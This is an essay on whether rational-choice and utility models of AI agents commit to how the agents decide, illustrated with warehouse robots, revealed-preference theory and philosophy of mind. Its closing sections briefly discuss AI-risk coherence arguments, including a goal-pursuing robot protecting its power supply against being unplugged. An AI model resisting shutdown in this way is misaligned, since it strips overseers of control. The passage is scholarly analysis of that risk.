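# Whether rational-choice models of AI agents commit to how the agents decide

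## What a rational-choice model says about an agent and what it leaves open

A rational-choice model predicts what an agent will do by assuming that it takes the best option available, given its preferences, its beliefs and, in a game, what the other players do. Economists developed such models for consumers and firms, and researchers now apply them to AI systems. People have long disagreed about how much the user of a model must believe about the agent's inner workings. Instrumentalists treat the model's preferences and beliefs as tools for predicting behaviour, and hold that they need not correspond to anything inside the agent. The economist Milton Friedman gave roughly this defence of models in which people choose "as if" they had done the calculations. Realists hold that in a good model the preferences and beliefs correspond to real states or processes in the agent.

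Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from a loading bay to a packing table. It can use a short aisle, which pallets sometimes block, or a longer route that is always clear. A sensor gives the chance that the short aisle is clear as a whole percentage from 0 to 100. One program for choosing the route is a table with a row for each of the 101 possible readings, with "long" in rows 0 to 75 and "short" in rows 76 to 100. Another program stores a number for each possible result (1 for an early parcel, 0.75 for one that comes the long way, 0 for one that gets stuck). It uses the sensor reading to calculate the average result of trying the short aisle, and sends the robot that way only if the average is above 0.75.

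The two programs pick the same route at every reading. They have the same policy, which is the complete map from situations to choices, but different decision procedures, which are the computations that take an agent from its inputs to its choice. One model with those three numbers in it predicts both robots perfectly until somebody changes the programs. Suppose a manager decides that a stuck parcel is a worse result than the program allows for and lowers its number from 0 to −1. The calculating program needs only that one edit, and the robot then takes the short aisle only above 87.5%. The table doesn't contain that number, so somebody has to work out that rows 76 to 87 should now read "long" and retype them.

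### Utilities and a gamble

The numbers in the calculating program are utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preference as a comparison in which an agent takes one option to be more desirable or choice-worthy than another. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. When the outcome of every option is certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 would do as well as 0, 0.75 and 1.

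With gambles, the gaps between the utilities matter too. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. When the sensor reads 80, the short aisle has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. This is more than the 0.75 for going round, so the robot takes the short aisle. When the sensor reads 70, the short aisle's expected utility is only 0.70, so the robot goes round.

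An observer who has never seen the code can recover the 0.75 that the engineer typed into the program, using a method Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926. The observer assigns the worst result a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, then finds the chance of the best result at which the agent is indifferent between gambling and taking the middle result for certain. That chance is the utility of the middle result. The robot switches routes between readings 75 and 76, so the observer gets 0.75 or slightly more. The observer would get the same figure for the robot that uses the table, although that robot contains no such number. Even for the calculating robot, the observer cannot tell from its choices whether the code contains 0, 0.75 and 1 or 1, 4 and 5, because stretching the scale or moving its zero point changes no choice.

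### What representation theorems prove

A representation theorem is a proof that choices meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising some utility function. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known one in the 1940s, for preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
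- Transitivity: if it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a given chance of B with some prize C otherwise is at least as good as the same chance of A with C otherwise.

An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

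The conditions rule out some preferences that many people have. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets in a hundred pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many also prefer 33 tickets in a hundred for $2,500 to 34 tickets in a hundred for $2,400. The second choice differs from the first only in that 66 tickets which paid $2,400 under either option now pay nothing under either, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 in the first choice to prefer the 34 tickets in the second. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both of the common choices best. The French economist Maurice Allais introduced problems of this kind in the early 1950s. A modeller can still fit both choices to expected utility by counting regret at giving up a sure thing as part of the outcome, but with enough freedom to redefine outcomes in this way,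 any behaviour fits some utility function.

The statistician Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to cases where the probabilities are not given. He derived a utility function and a unique probability function from six conditions on preferences. According to *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability*, theorems like Savage's do not guarantee that the probability function measures the agent's confidence in anything, although it is usually interpreted as the agent's beliefs.

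Real observers also see only a finite list of choices, not preferences over every conceivable lottery. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about such lists, where the choices are purchases at known prices. Any purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function, because, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a function that gives every bundle of goods the same number fits them all. Afriat's theorem therefore concerns utility functions on which more is better, and even two purchases can be inconsistent with every such function. Say apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a shopper spends $9 on four apples and one pear when one apple and four pears would have cost $6. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends $9 on one apple and four pears when the old bundle would have cost $6. The first purchase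 requires the apple-heavy bundle to have the higher utility, while the second requires it to have the lower.

Afriat proved that the absence of such cycles, of any length, is all it takes. If the data contain none, then there is a utility function, increasing in the goods, for which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. The proof shows how to build it. For each purchase t, with prices p(t) and bundle x(t), the analyst looks for a utility level u(t) and a positive weight λ(t) such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

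u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) p(t)·(x(s) − x(t)).

Standard linear programming finds the numbers u(t) and λ(t) or shows that none exist. If they exist, the utility of any bundle x is the smallest of the values u(t) + λ(t) p(t)·(x − x(t)). The analyst computes all of this after the purchases have been made, using only prices and quantities.

The resulting utility function is also concave, which means roughly that extra units add less and less. Any purchases that fit a utility function on which some nearby bundle is always better will also fit a concave one. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) explains that the two hypotheses therefore have the same empirical content. So if a purchasing program had a non-concave utility function written into its code and always maximised it, no finite record of its purchases could show that the function was non-concave.

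The agent need not be human. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) applies Afriat's theorem to a radar: an observer records the radar's inputs and responses, and tests whether the responses could come from a utility maximiser. The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes similar tests for language models in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). He reviews evidence that includes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, divide budgets in four kinds of task. They scored its choices on an index of how far one must shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions. A perfectly consistent record scores 1, the fruit shopper above scores 0.67, and GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997. The tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the test was not severe. Even a perfect score would leave open which of many possible utility functions to attribute to the model, as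 Andrews stresses, and it would not show what went on inside the network while it answered.

### From a fitted function to a working one

A utility function may fit an agent's choices, but concluding that the agent uses it takes a further premise. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the philosophers Meacham and Weisberg (2011) compare this step to describing a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, which fits the machine's behaviour but is false. In their longer example, Sherlock Holmes is a perfect maximiser of expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger but continues to protect her. Since his preferences between actions are unchanged, a representation theorem still assigns him the utilities he had before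 the blow.

One can object that such a Holmes is impossible, because a desire that doesn't influence action isn't a desire. Many economists would go further and take the revealed-preference view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. On that view, there is nothing the blow could have changed. Meacham and Weisberg reply that anyone who argues this way is adding an assumption about minds that the theorem does not contain.

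Such a case is easy to construct for a machine. Suppose we overwrite the calculating robot's three stored values and connect the old table to its wheels. The new values stay in memory but don't affect how the robot moves. It would be odd to call them the robot's preferences, so the objection is right about the word "preferences". But the rewiring makes no difference to the theorem, which depends only on the robot's choices.

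Defenders of expected utility theory mostly grant that it does not specify a method for making decisions. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* treats maximising expected utility as a standard for judging the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. An agent can meet the standard without having the concept of expected utility.

### Best responses

When the result of a choice depends on what another agent does, the model must also include a prediction of what that agent will do. Suppose two robots are at opposite ends of an aisle wide enough for only one. Each can go or wait. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the northern robot's utility and the second is the southern robot's.

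| | South goes | South waits |
|---|---|---|
| **North goes** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **North waits** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice with the highest utility given what the other player does. If South waits, North's best response is to go, which gives it a utility of 3 rather than 1. If South goes, North's best response is to wait, which gives it 2 rather than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the others. This game has two equilibria in which neither robot randomizes. In one, North goes and South waits, and in the other, South goes and North waits. In a third equilibrium, each robot goes with probability one half, which gives the other an expected utility of 1.5 whether it goes or waits.

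In an equilibrium, each robot's choice is a best response to the other's, but the robots can reach those choices in very different ways. Two robots that model each other's reasoning may settle on "North goes, South waits". Two robots with no representation of each other may do the same if their only instruction is that the one from the north has priority. The two kinds of robot behave differently if the northern robot breaks down and never moves. A southern robot that works out best responses goes ahead, while one that follows the priority rule waits.

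### Training, reward and language model agents

Most current AI systems have no hand-written utilities. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats the main families of algorithms as different ways to solve the same optimisation problem. The agents they produce can work differently inside. Q-learning produces an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, and the resulting agent need not contain any such estimates.

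An agent's utility function is whatever best describes the choices it makes after training, and is easily confused with the reward, which is part of the training set-up. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on a poor policy with no outward sign. When that happens, a model that uses the reward as the utility function gets even the agent's choices wrong. The word "model" can also cause confusion, because economists use it to mean a specification of preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept, while reinforcement learning researchers usually mean the rules by which the environment changes and gives rewards.

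A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further, often by reinforcement, to be useful. They turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Software gives the model a task, the model writes an action such as a search or a command, and the software carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there. Its choices depend on its training and on everything in that text, including any role the instructions assign it. Andrews therefore recommends fixing a role for each batch of test questions, since it isn't obvious that a network's answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role.

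### Three claims

Someone who applies a rational-choice model to an AI agent could be making any of three claims. The claim about choices is only that the agent chooses as the model predicts. The claim about states is that the agent has inner states that work like the model's beliefs and preferences and cause its choices. The claim about the procedure is that the agent carries out the model's calculation, for example by comparing expected utilities.

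All three are true of the calculating robot. Only the claim about choices is true of the robot with the table. Its sensor reading functions as a belief, but no part of the table functions as a preference. An agent can also have the states without the procedure. For example, a neural network might receive a stored estimate of the chance of a clear aisle and stored values for the three results, and have learnt from worked examples which route to output. If the estimate or one of the values changes, the route changes as it should, at least in cases close to the examples. Yet the network may never multiply a probability by a value.

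In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction between three levels at which one can explain a device that processes information, such as a cash register. The highest, the computational level, covers what the register does, which is add, and why addition is the right operation for a bill. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and the steps by which it adds them, and the implementation level covers its wheels or transistors. None of the three claims concerns implementation. The claim about choices belongs on the computational level and the claim about the procedure on the algorithmic level. The claim about states also belongs on the algorithmic level, but it commits only to certain representations and leaves open the steps that use them.

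Economists studying people usually have little to go on beyond their subjects' choices and what people say about them. With an AI agent, a researcher can also make copies and put every copy in the same position, or generate more choice problems than any volunteer would sit through, which Andrews counts as an advantage of testing language models. The researcher can also change one quantity inside the agent and see whether its choice changes. This takes a minute with the warehouse robots, but a large neural network consists of billions of unlabeled numbers, and finding the ones that work as a preference, if any do, is a research problem.

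Machines also often face situations unlike those they were trained or observed in, which researchers call distribution shift. A claim about choices rests on past behaviour, and applying it to new situations assumes that whatever produced the old choices will keep producing choices of the same kind. If the warehouse opens a third aisle with its own sensor, the calculating program needs one more line of the same arithmetic, but the table has no row for it.

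## The expert billiard player: the dispute over "as if" explanations

In a 1953 essay on method, Milton Friedman proposed predicting an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he shoots as if he knew the formulas for the best path of the ball, could judge every angle by eye, solved the formulas instantly and then hit the ball exactly as they required. Friedman thought this hypothesis would predict very well, but he was making a claim only about the shots players choose, and didn't believe that they do any such calculation. He was confident in the predictions because nobody could be an expert without somehow arriving at nearly the same shots as the formulas.

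Friedman reasoned the same way about firms. In economic theory, a profit-maximising firm expands production until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would bring in. Business owners may tell a researcher that they do something else, such as setting prices by average cost. Friedman gave such answers about as much weight as an eighty-year-old's explanation for having lived so long. Habit or even chance may drive a firm's decisions, but the firm prospers and grows if those decisions happen to match a profit maximiser's. Otherwise it shrinks, unless somebody keeps putting money in. The firms still in business therefore behave roughly as if they had done the calculation. Friedman put even more weight on the hypothesis's record, since economists had applied it many times without seeing it fail, though he admitted that this evidence was hard to document.

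An "as if" hypothesis holds only in some circumstances, and Friedman illustrated this with falling objects. In a vacuum, an object falls a distance s = ½gt², where t is the time in seconds and g is about 32 feet per second per second. A heavy ball dropped from a roof behaves as if it were in a vacuum, but a feather doesn't, and neither does a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. The formula predicts that this ball will fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and reach 800 feet per second, but air resistance stops it accelerating well before it reaches that speed. Friedman concluded that we have to find the formula's limits by seeing where it works, rather than by asking whether air pressure is "close to zero", and that the list of circumstances where it works is part of the hypothesis.

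This is good advice for anyone who can drop objects and time them, but it helps less with a drop that nobody has tried. A physicist who understands air resistance can calculate the error for such a drop in advance. Friedman accepted that a more general theory has this advantage. He also discussed the leaves of a tree, which grow more densely where there is more sun, as if each leaf had worked out the best place to be. He preferred the explanation that sunlight makes leaves grow because it belongs to a theory that covers many other phenomena and has survived more tests, not because it is more realistic. But in both examples, the broader theory is also the one that describes the mechanism.

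### What selection needs in order to work

The idea that markets select for good decisions was in print before Friedman's essay. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian proposed dropping the assumption that firms maximise profit and treating the economy as a system that selects among what firms try. *Special Issue Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on evolutionary theories of strategy, observes that Alchian expected selection to favour the relatively better firms, while Friedman used it to defend the assumption that firms reach the optimum.

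In an invented town, bakeries sell bread at $4 a loaf. Flour costs $2 a loaf, rent is $90 a day, and overtime adds q²/100 dollars a day for a bakery that makes q loaves. Daily profit is therefore 2q − q²/100 − 90, which peaks at $10 when q is 100. No baker knows this, and each makes the same number of loaves every day out of habit. Bakeries that lose money close, so only those that make between 69 and 131 loaves survive. An economist who predicts that each surviving bakery makes 100 loaves will be wrong by at most 31, which may be accurate enough.

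Then the price of flour falls to $1. The best output is now 150 loaves, and a baker who calculated it would switch the next morning. The survivors carry on as before. If bread stays at $4, each now earns at least $69 a day, so none of them closes and nothing pushes them toward 150. A bakery that made 140 loaves would now be close to the optimum, but it went out of business when flour was at its old price.

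Selection kept the bakeries near the optimum for a while because four conditions held. Some bakers started with good habits, and selection can't pick a rule that nobody has tried. The habits also lasted. Friedman allowed that a firm's behaviour might be due to chance, but a baker who decides by rolling dice every morning carries no advantage from a lucky month into the next. Survival depended on the same quantity that the bakeries maximise in the model. Finally, costs stayed the same for long enough that bakers with bad habits went bankrupt.

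In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter published a critique of Friedman. According to Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), Winter tried to identify when selection could favour maximisers at all. In formal models where firms can grow only out of their own earnings, selection favours profit maximisers, but the economy as a whole needn't become efficient, because prices change as firms grow and shrink. When firms can also grow by attracting investors, selection may not favour maximisers.

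Practice explains why the billiard player's shots match the formulas, just as bankruptcy explained the bakeries' behaviour. On a table with slower cloth and softer cushions, the formulas give the new best shots immediately, while the player will probably miss for a time. How long depends on what he learnt from practice. Of two players whose records on the old table could be identical, one who memorised thousands of shots has to start again, while one who acquired a feel for how balls lose speed may need only a few minutes.

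Reinforcement learning is also a kind of selection, since the training algorithm adjusts the policy toward actions that earned reward. If training went well, Friedman's argument supports "as if" predictions in situations like the ones in training, but not elsewhere. To predict what the agent will do in other situations, it helps to know whether training has produced something like a habit or something like a calculation of the best action.

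### Whether preferences are anything more than choices

Friedman could stay vague about what preferences are, but the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took a firmer line in 2008, when they defended what they called "mindless economics". In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) classify this position as behaviourism and attribute three claims to it: first, only choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory; second, a theory's content is just what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory; and third, a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. On this view, economists cannot sensibly ask whether the calculating robot has preferences that the robot with the table lacks. One attraction of the view is that it stops economists from arguing about differences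 that no choice could reveal.

Dietrich and List object that the evidence for a theory is different from its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist could use only choices as evidence and still hold that choices are evidence of something else, as the phrase "revealed preference" suggests. Dietrich and List also see no reason to fix the list of admissible evidence forever, since better instruments have often made hidden things observable.

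Their own position, mentalism, rests on how other sciences treat things nobody can see directly. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories need them. The best theories of economic decisions contain things that play the roles of preferences and beliefs. So, unless there is independent reason to doubt those theories, economists should provisionally accept that real states play these roles, which amounts to the claim about states.

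Mentalism doesn't imply that a preference is a particular kind of event in the brain. Suppose a cat comes into the kitchen when its owner is preparing food. We can explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If the smell of food now comes from the living room, a small change to the explanation is enough to predict that the cat will go there. We would have to rebuild an explanation in terms of individual neurons from the start, if anyone could build one at all. Dietrich and List compare this to diagnosing a computer that crashes after someone installs new software, where a sensible person looks for a bug before tracing electrons through the processor.

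Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show why how an agent decides matters even to someone who only wants predictions. A dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small apple are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples produces both choices. The natural explanation is that he likes large apples but is too polite to take the largest. A modeller could also fit the choices exactly by giving him preferences over pairs, each consisting of an apple and the set it came from. Both explanations fit every choice so far, but only politeness also suggests what the guest will do when he is alone with the fruit bowl. The modeller would have to add more pairs to cover that case.

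A behaviourist can reply that what the guest does alone is another choice, and that observing it will settle the matter. This is true, but it means waiting for the observation. The decision theorist Peter Wakker, whom Dietrich and List cite, accepts Friedman's argument when the aim is to predict a limited range of phenomena chosen in advance. When a model has to cover unforeseen cases, Wakker thinks it is better for its processes to match the real ones.

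### Behavioural economics and Moscati's reply

Many behavioural economists agree with Wakker. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein have written that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it identifies the actual causes of behaviour. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, is a leading behavioural model of risky choice. In this model, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and replace probabilities with "decision weights".

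Applying the model takes some work even for a simple gamble. Suppose a ticket has a 50% chance of paying $100, a 30% chance of paying $50 and a 20% chance of paying nothing. Let the value of money be the number of dollars, and let the weight of a probability p be p². The weight on $100 is 0.5² = 0.25. The weight on $50 is the weight of the 80% chance of getting at least $50, minus the weight already given to $100, or 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39. The ticket is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.39 × 50 = 44.5, compared with an average payout of $65.

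The economist Ivan Moscati doubts that anybody does this before deciding whether to buy a ticket. Psychologists have found that people struggle with much easier calculations, and it would be odd for someone who knows the true probability to turn it into a weight they know to be distorted and then rely on that. Moscati concludes that behavioural models are "as if" models too. He extends the argument to simple rules of thumb, whose supporters present them as descriptions of what people do. With the priority heuristic, for example, a person first compares the worst outcomes of two gambles and picks the gamble with the better one if the difference is at least a tenth of the best prize. Otherwise, the person compares the chances of the worst outcomes, and then the best outcomes. But people are not supposed to use the rule when one gamble has at least twice the expected value of the other, so they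 would first have to do the calculation that the rule is meant to avoid.

Moscati argues that the only evidence for the idea that people do these calculations unconsciously would be the choices it predicts, which already support an "as if" model. This seems to overlook other evidence, because different unconscious procedures can lead to the same choice but differ in how long they take or in which information a person looks at first. His argument from the difficulty of the arithmetic also doesn't apply to machines. A computer can easily multiply a probability by a value, and an engineer can check whether a simple program does so by reading its code.

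Moscati's general position is a form of antirealism. He accepts that people and their minds exist, but he thinks the hidden parts of current decision models are often fictions, and he suspends judgement on whether any of them are real. He rejects the argument that preferences are real because our best theories include them, since he thinks no single decision theory is well established. Expected utility, prospect theory and the heuristic models all have defenders, and they posit incompatible things. Dietrich and List could answer that most of these rivals still contain something that works as a preference, though this is harder to argue for the heuristic models.

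Moscati isn't a behaviourist, however, and calls his view "as-if mentalism". He thinks economists need stories about preferences to explain choices and to work out how behaviour would change if something in the decision mechanism changed. The warehouse robots show a limit to this second use. The story "the robot now regards a stuck parcel as worse" may be useful for both robots, but only the calculating robot has a component that one could change to make the story true.

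### Beliefs and desires without the mathematics

Tiefensee (2015), in *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, separates the ordinary idea that agents choose the best means to their ends, given their beliefs, from the mathematics that represents this as maximising expected utility. Since a utility function is only one of many ways to represent the same preferences, the mathematical statement can only be an "as if" claim. Realists and instrumentalists should therefore argue about whether agents really have beliefs and desires that lead them to choose the best means to their ends. If Tiefensee is right, Moscati's evidence about arithmetic counts against the claim that agents calculate expected utility, but not against the claim that they have such beliefs and desires.

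This is helpful for people, but it goes too far for machines, because a claim about an artificial agent's procedure can be literally true or false. The calculating robot multiplies stored numbers by probabilities. It uses those numbers even though others would have worked as well.

Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, uses a restaurant menu to illustrate a separate difficulty with the claim about states. A diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. Then she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and she starts to lean toward the Xi'an noodles. Experiments have found this pattern many times. It looks irrational, because adding an option she won't choose shouldn't reverse her preference between the other two.

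Andrew Howes and colleagues explained such reversals in 2016 with a model in which the diner has a stable ranking of the dishes but gets only noisy samples from it. Her sense that Xi'an noodles are clearly better than Lanzhou noodles is a hint that the Xi'an noodles rank high, so it is reasonable for her to use it. The philosopher Thomas Icard developed a different view of sampling for degrees of belief, which a Galton box can illustrate. Balls fall through an upright board studded with pegs and pile up at the bottom in a bell curve. Each ball is a sample from the curve, but nothing in the box represents the curve. On a view like this, the diner's preferences are her dispositions to produce one sample or another, and there needn't be a hidden ranking behind them.

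Aronowitz adjusts the two accounts so that they have the same equations, inputs and outputs, but they still describe the diner differently. On the first account, her preferences are consistent, but she sometimes acts against them. On the account based on Icard's view, she always acts on her preferences, but they aren't consistent from one menu to another.

These accounts are hard to decide between. Decision theory can't settle the matter, because it treats an ideal agent only as a function from situations to choices, with no particular parts. Brain scans would help only if they revealed a tidy ranking of dishes, which would make the dispositions look needlessly complicated. Failing to find one wouldn't rule out a hidden ranking, because that account doesn't require the brain to store the ranking in any recognisable form, and nobody has a test for what counts as a preference among neurons.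 The hidden ranking is the simpler explanation for someone whose choices hardly vary, and the dispositions are simpler for someone whose choices vary wildly. Aronowitz thinks that real people are somewhere in between, and that settling the question will take new standards that are partly about what makes an imperfect agent rational.

The two accounts make the same predictions because they use the same equations, but the choice between them matters to anyone who wants to give the diner what she prefers. Even complete access to a machine's code might not settle every question about its preferences, because engineers could know that a program draws noisy samples from some process and still disagree about which part of it to label "preferences".

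### Dennett's intentional stance

Tiefensee herself thinks realists and instrumentalists both misunderstand rationality, which she takes to be a standard rather than a description. She follows the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can credit people with beliefs and desires only by interpreting them so that most of what they do makes sense. People can sometimes be irrational, but something whose behaviour made no sense at all wouldn't count as an agent.

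Daniel Dennett built a general account of the mind on a similar idea. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its physical state. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designer intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then predicts that it will do what best serves those wants given those beliefs. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires in the full sense. He denied that this made them mere fictions, arguing that the patterns the method picks out are really there in the behaviour.

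One of his examples is a programmer's remark that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was accurate and useful to an opponent, although no line of the program stated such a rule. The tendency came from many parts working together. A researcher who searched the program for a stored belief about queens would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the description was false.

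One worry is that the intentional stance attributes preferences too readily. Its predictions are as accurate for the robot with the table as for the calculating robot, so both would have preferences about parcels. A follower of Dennett can accept this and add that, for such a simple device, using the stance has little advantage over reading the table. A realist will say that nothing in the table works as a preference, however accurate the predictions are.

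Philosophers have recently applied views like Dennett's to language models. In 2025 David Chalmers proposed a cautious version that attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to a system if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the corresponding beliefs and desires. This leaves open whether the system has real ones. In a 2024 paper on ChatGPT, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein had argued that language models have internal representations, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether they have stable dispositions to act. One difficulty is deciding which behaviour to interpret, since a network's answers vary with the role it has been given. The answers may show no consistent set of beliefs when pooled across roles. They are more consistent within a single role, but beliefs attributed on that basis may belong to a character and not the network.

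### Why coherence comes free only for behaviour

This difficulty is an instance of a general point about AI agents that the philosopher Nicholas Shea makes in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026). He calls an account of agency "outcome-directedness" if it is based only on behaviour, such as whether a system tends to bring about certain results. "Goal-directedness" requires real internal representations of goals and some way of calculating how to reach them.

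Suppose engineers give a warehouse robot two planning modules. One represents the goal of having every parcel on the packing table, and the other represents the goal of having them all in the loading bay. Each plans perfectly, and they take turns controlling the wheels. The robot carries a parcel to the table, carries it back, and starts again, so each trip undoes the one before. Yet the robot meets the conditions of a simple account of goal-directedness, because it has real representations of goals and calculates with them.

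Someone who looks only at behaviour would not attribute either goal to this robot, because neither makes sense of what it does over a whole day. Coherence is built into outcome-directedness, because attributing a goal from behaviour already means finding a pattern in which the system's actions mostly work together. On a realist view, however, each internal representation can have its content independently of the others, so we can find one goal inside a system without learning whether its other goals fit with it. Shea concludes that realist accounts of agency should add a requirement of coherence.

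The consistency Shea has in mind can be imperfect, as it is in people. A person at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to have the respect of friends who are watching. To get much of either, they have to trade one goal off against the other in a fairly stable way, rather than sacrificing respect for food at one moment and food for respect at the next. Shea treats the mechanisms that produce this stability as one dimension along which a system can be more or less of an agent. They become more important as planning becomes more sophisticated, because a system with more ways to pursue its goals can also work against itself in more ways. Engineers who want coherent agents will have to design the architecture or training to produce this stability.

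The same gap affects anyone who tries to build a rational-choice model from an AI agent's internals. A single utility function includes all the trade-offs between the agent's goals. A researcher who finds a representation of one goal in a network, and even shows that it influences behaviour, still can't predict what the agent will do when that goal conflicts with another. The researcher also needs to know how the agent weighs the two goals and whether that weighting is stable over time.

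## The robot that only twitches: goals that fit any behaviour

Inferring a network's goals from its behaviour alone is a problem because some utility function fits any behaviour. Researchers who look for goals inside the network instead may find too few to predict what it will do.

Suppose a robot lies on a workshop floor while its motors play back a long list of random numbers, so that it twitches. Its history at any moment is everything it has observed and done so far. Now define a utility function that gives 1 at each step if the robot does what its program makes it do after that history, and 0 if it does anything else. Over a thousand steps the robot scores 1,000. No other behaviour could score more, so the robot is a perfect maximiser of this function. (If a wrong move could keep the robot running for longer, the function also has to give 0 at every step after the first wrong move.)

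The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used such a robot in 2018 to criticise a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from coherence arguments, according to which an agent can lose things it values and get nothing in return if its preferences break the conditions of expected utility theory. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If the agent starts with an apple and pays a cent for each swap to something it prefers, it can trade the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, and end up with the same fruit and three cents less. On this argument, a very capable AI would avoid such losses, so it would maximise expected utility. It would therefore pursue goals, and it would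 be dangerous if those goals differed from ours.

Shah objected to the inference that an AI that maximises utility must pursue goals. Every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that an AI maximises one doesn't rule out any behaviour, even twitching on the floor. A robot that only twitches doesn't pursue anything in the ordinary sense. It gathers no resources and doesn't try to stop anyone from unplugging it. But a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply.

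Shah still thought that people would probably build AI systems with goals, but this is a prediction about what people want from machines, and no theorem implies it. He also expected an agent that maximises a utility function written explicitly into it to pursue goals most of the time, since a function somebody can write down has to be fairly simple. So we would learn something about the robot from knowing that it decides this way, but not from knowing only that its choices maximise some utility function.

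### Which utility functions to allow

The twitching robot's utility function fits because it can depend on the robot's entire history. If utility can depend only on which fruit an agent ends up with, no utility function fits an agent that picks the apple over the pear, the pear over the quince and the quince over the apple. Afriat's assumption that more is better also restricts the utility function, which makes his test informative.

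Such a restriction can also be too strict. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, which leaves her in the same place with less money. She wanted the trip, so she hasn't been tricked. Whoever fits the model has to decide, without help from the theorems, which parts of a history may matter to the agent. Knowing how an AI agent was trained may help. Developers usually reward results, and an agent that runs in circles gets little reward, so it is reasonable to expect the agent to have preferences about results. But that expectation depends on knowledge of the training, and Shah's point was that we need some such extra premise.

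It also helps to name a goal before looking at new cases. Say we have watched a robot cross the floor to its charger several times. If we suppose that it wants to reach the charger, we can predict that it will go round a box in its way and change direction if somebody moves the charger. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong. A utility function copied from the robot's policy would fit whatever the robot did in any situation, so no observation could count against it. We also couldn't use it to predict what the robot would do in a new situation, because we would need to know the policy before we could write the function down.

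### Whether there is pressure toward coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks Shah's conclusion is too strong because a consideration can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling out others. She also argues that coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has, not only on whether an observer can find a utility function for its behaviour.

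She compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, an AI assistant might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to one with morning classes for $7, and then accept $1 off for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. An observer could say that the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, its makers have a reason to fix it, and more consistent competitors have an advantage over it.

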